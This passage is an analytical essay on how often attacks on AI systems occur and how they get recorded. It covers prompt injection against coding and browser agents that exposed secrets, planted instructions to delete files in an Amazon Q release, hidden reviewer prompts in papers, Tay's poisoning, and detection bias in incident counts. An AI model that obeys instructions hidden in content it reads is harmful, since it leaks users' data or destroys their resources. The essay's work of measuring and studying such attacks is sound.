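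Language models have since changed what a simple attack can achieve. In 2022, blurring an image might get one phishing page past a filter, whereas a sentence in plain English may now get an assistant to send out files or run a command. *The Runtime Is the Bug* describes a January 2026 review of 78 studies in which Maloyan and Namiot found reported success rates above 85% when attackers adapted to the defence. The review is a preprint, and its figures come from experiments. But if real attackers prefer easy methods, as Apruzzese and colleagues argued, we should now expect more attacks on models than in 2022, because some of the easiest methods work on models.

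### Attacks on models outside the laboratory

Ordinary weaknesses played a large part in several of the best-documented incidents of 2026. The LiteLLM attackers stole passwords through a poisoned package, and the developers' agents that broke into other organisations relied heavily on exposed passwords and familiar software flaws. But attackers have also targeted learned components in real attacks.

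MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, labels each case study as either an incident or an exercise. In one exercise, researchers got malware past a commercial detector made by Cylance. In one incident, a tax fraud in China, two people bought photographs of faces, turned them into videos and used altered phones to feed these to a face-recognition system in place of the camera's picture. They used the access they gained to issue false invoices that brought in about $77 million.

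Another incident was the data poisoning of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, so groups of users, who needed only Twitter accounts, sent it abuse until it produced abuse of its own. Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

The number of ATLAS case studies is a poor measure of how often criminals attack models. The total includes exercises as well as incidents, and some of the incidents involve ordinary software. In 2022, for example, attackers slipped a malicious package into test versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Counting attacks on learned components would require leaving out the exercises and checking which part of the system the attacker exploited in each remaining case.

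Distillation may be the largest attack on learned models so far, if the accusations by Anthropic and the US agencies are right.

Much of the public evidence on prompt injection comes from researchers. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets ranged from Claude for Chrome to an agent's memory. *The Runtime Is the Bug* describes earlier work by the researcher Aonan Guan, who hid instructions in content on the code-sharing site GitHub. Coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub then exposed secrets in their own output. These demonstrations prove that the attacks are possible, but they don't measure how many criminals have tried them.

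In March 2026, Anthropic said that the threats to agents it listed came from research, not observed incidents. The statement carries some weight because a company with so many users might be expected to see attacks early. But much of the damage from an injection happens where the developer cannot see it, in a customer's email system or files, and the customer may never report it.

People have also planted instructions for AI systems outside the laboratory. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found hidden text in 17 research papers telling AI reviewers to give a favourable review. The same month, an attacker inserted instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Amazon said that an error kept the instructions from running and that no customer resources were affected. The attacker had exploited poorly restricted access to the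 product's source code to plant a prompt, the reverse of the case in Microsoft's framework, where injected text gave access to an old flaw.

Neither case shows how many attacks succeeded. An author can hide an instruction in a paper that no AI system reads, and a system that does read it may ignore it. Even a complete survey of the web would therefore count only attempts, unless somebody also tested how assistants responded to the pages.

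Security companies can observe some attempted attacks directly. SecurityBrief UK reports on 30 days of data from late 2025 collected by Lakera, a security company owned by Check Point. Mateo Rojas-Carulla, who leads Lakera's research on agents, said attackers quickly changed their techniques as new functions appeared in live systems. The data came partly from customers who use Lakera's filter and partly from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a game in which people try to trick AI agents. Players attack because the game invites them to, and companies that buy a filter may face more attacks than others. The insurer can therefore use the data to learn what attackers try, but not how often an ordinary insurer should expect a malicious letter.

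Check Point supplies evidence for both sides, since one of its teams reported old bugs and another reported attacks on models. The company sells protection for AI agents, so it stands to gain from either kind of threat.

### Which failures get recorded

CVE is poorly suited to recording weaknesses that many models share, so counting its entries will make AI security look more like ordinary IT security than it is. Reporting policies have a similar effect, because many AI vendors in the Edinburgh study excluded jailbreaks or offered no way to report flaws.

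Ordinary flaws in AI products can also be missing from the CVE catalogue. Microsoft paid Check Point's researchers $10,000 but issued no CVE because the framework was not yet generally available. Google paid $3,133.70 for a flaw in its development kit and had issued no CVE by early August. Tal says that Cloudflare rated two of the findings as critical and paid for them, but published neither a CVE nor an advisory, citing a project policy. Companies can also run the affected software themselves, and one still using a version from January would find no mention in the release notes that the later version fixed critical flaws.

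*The Runtime Is the Bug* points out that scanners can still detect a flaw that has no CVE by using vendors' advisories and other sources. But without a CVE, it is harder to match reports of the same flaw and to find the products that contain it. Counts of CVEs are biased in both directions, because they leave out many failures of models and also some of the best examples of flaws inherited from ordinary IT.

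Victims notice some attacks far more easily than others. Criminals who steal a customer database often demand money or offer the data for sale, and the victim finds out. A poisoned model may give slightly wrong answers for years. The effect on the record is easy to calculate:

recorded ratio of A to B = true ratio × (chance that someone notices A ÷ chance that someone notices B)

Suppose 100 insurers have a database stolen and another 100 install a poisoned model. If victims notice 90% of the thefts and 5% of the poisonings, the record will contain 90 thefts and 5 poisonings, a ratio of 18 to 1, even though the two problems are equally common. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so researchers cannot simply correct the record for them.

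Counts of attacks on models also depend on how people classify incidents. If the insurer's assistant follows instructions in a letter and sends out a claim file, the insurer might report a data breach caused by a misdirected email, and a researcher counting such attacks would miss it. An investigator would have to find the letter and suspect it to recognize the attack. EchoLeak's official categories, first command injection and then plain injection, also don't indicate that a model was involved.

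Researchers and companies also choose what to publish. They present successful attacks at conferences but usually don't report failed attempts. Payments may also influence which flaws people look for. Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub paid $500 for Guan's findings that injected text could expose secrets, far less than Microsoft paid for the deserialisation flaw. Three payments are too few to establish a pattern, and the flaws differed in severity. But if such differences are common, researchers who need the money will look for bugs in code, and those bugs will be overrepresented in the record.

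### What 272 experts expected

These records are uneven, so people may turn to expert opinion instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI over the next five years. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

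Security vulnerabilities in AI systems were one of the 24 risks but not among the five most severe. Weapons and cyberattacks were, but that category covers people who use AI to attack others. In every category, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 5% or more, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts also considered finance and insurance highly vulnerable to security flaws in AI systems.

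Saeri and colleagues say that these figures summarise beliefs about the future and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies. Small changes in the definition of a catastrophe could also have changed the figures. The study is of little use for deciding between the four views, because its category for security vulnerabilities covers development tools and hardware as well as models. An expert worried about stolen passwords and one worried about backdoors in weights could have given that category the same score.

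### Frequency and priorities

Even rough frequencies can help the insurer decide what to do first. Suppose it estimates from past incidents a 5% chance each year of losing £2 million through an old flaw in its agent framework, and a 0.5% chance of losing the same amount through a poisoned model. The expected losses are £100,000 and £10,000 a year. Updating the framework is cheap and removes the flaw, while checking a model for poisoning is expensive and unreliable, so the insurer should update the framework first.

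Gaps in the record can change this calculation. If people notice only one poisoned model in ten, and the insurer based its estimate on those, the real chance is 5% and the two risks are equal. The insurer would still be right to start with the update, because of its cost, but it would be wrong to treat poisoning as minor. Past frequency is also a poor guide when the systems are changing. If an insurer's assistant could only answer questions last year but now sends email, the insurer has no relevant history for it.

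How often an attack happens has no bearing on whether its mechanism is new. SQL injection was new in the late 1990s, when few people had heard of it, but was most common around 2010, when competent web developers already knew how it worked. A forger who used the weights of an insurer's model to calculate a change to a photograph would be using a mechanism that has no equivalent in attacks on login forms, even if no insurer had ever caught such a forgery.
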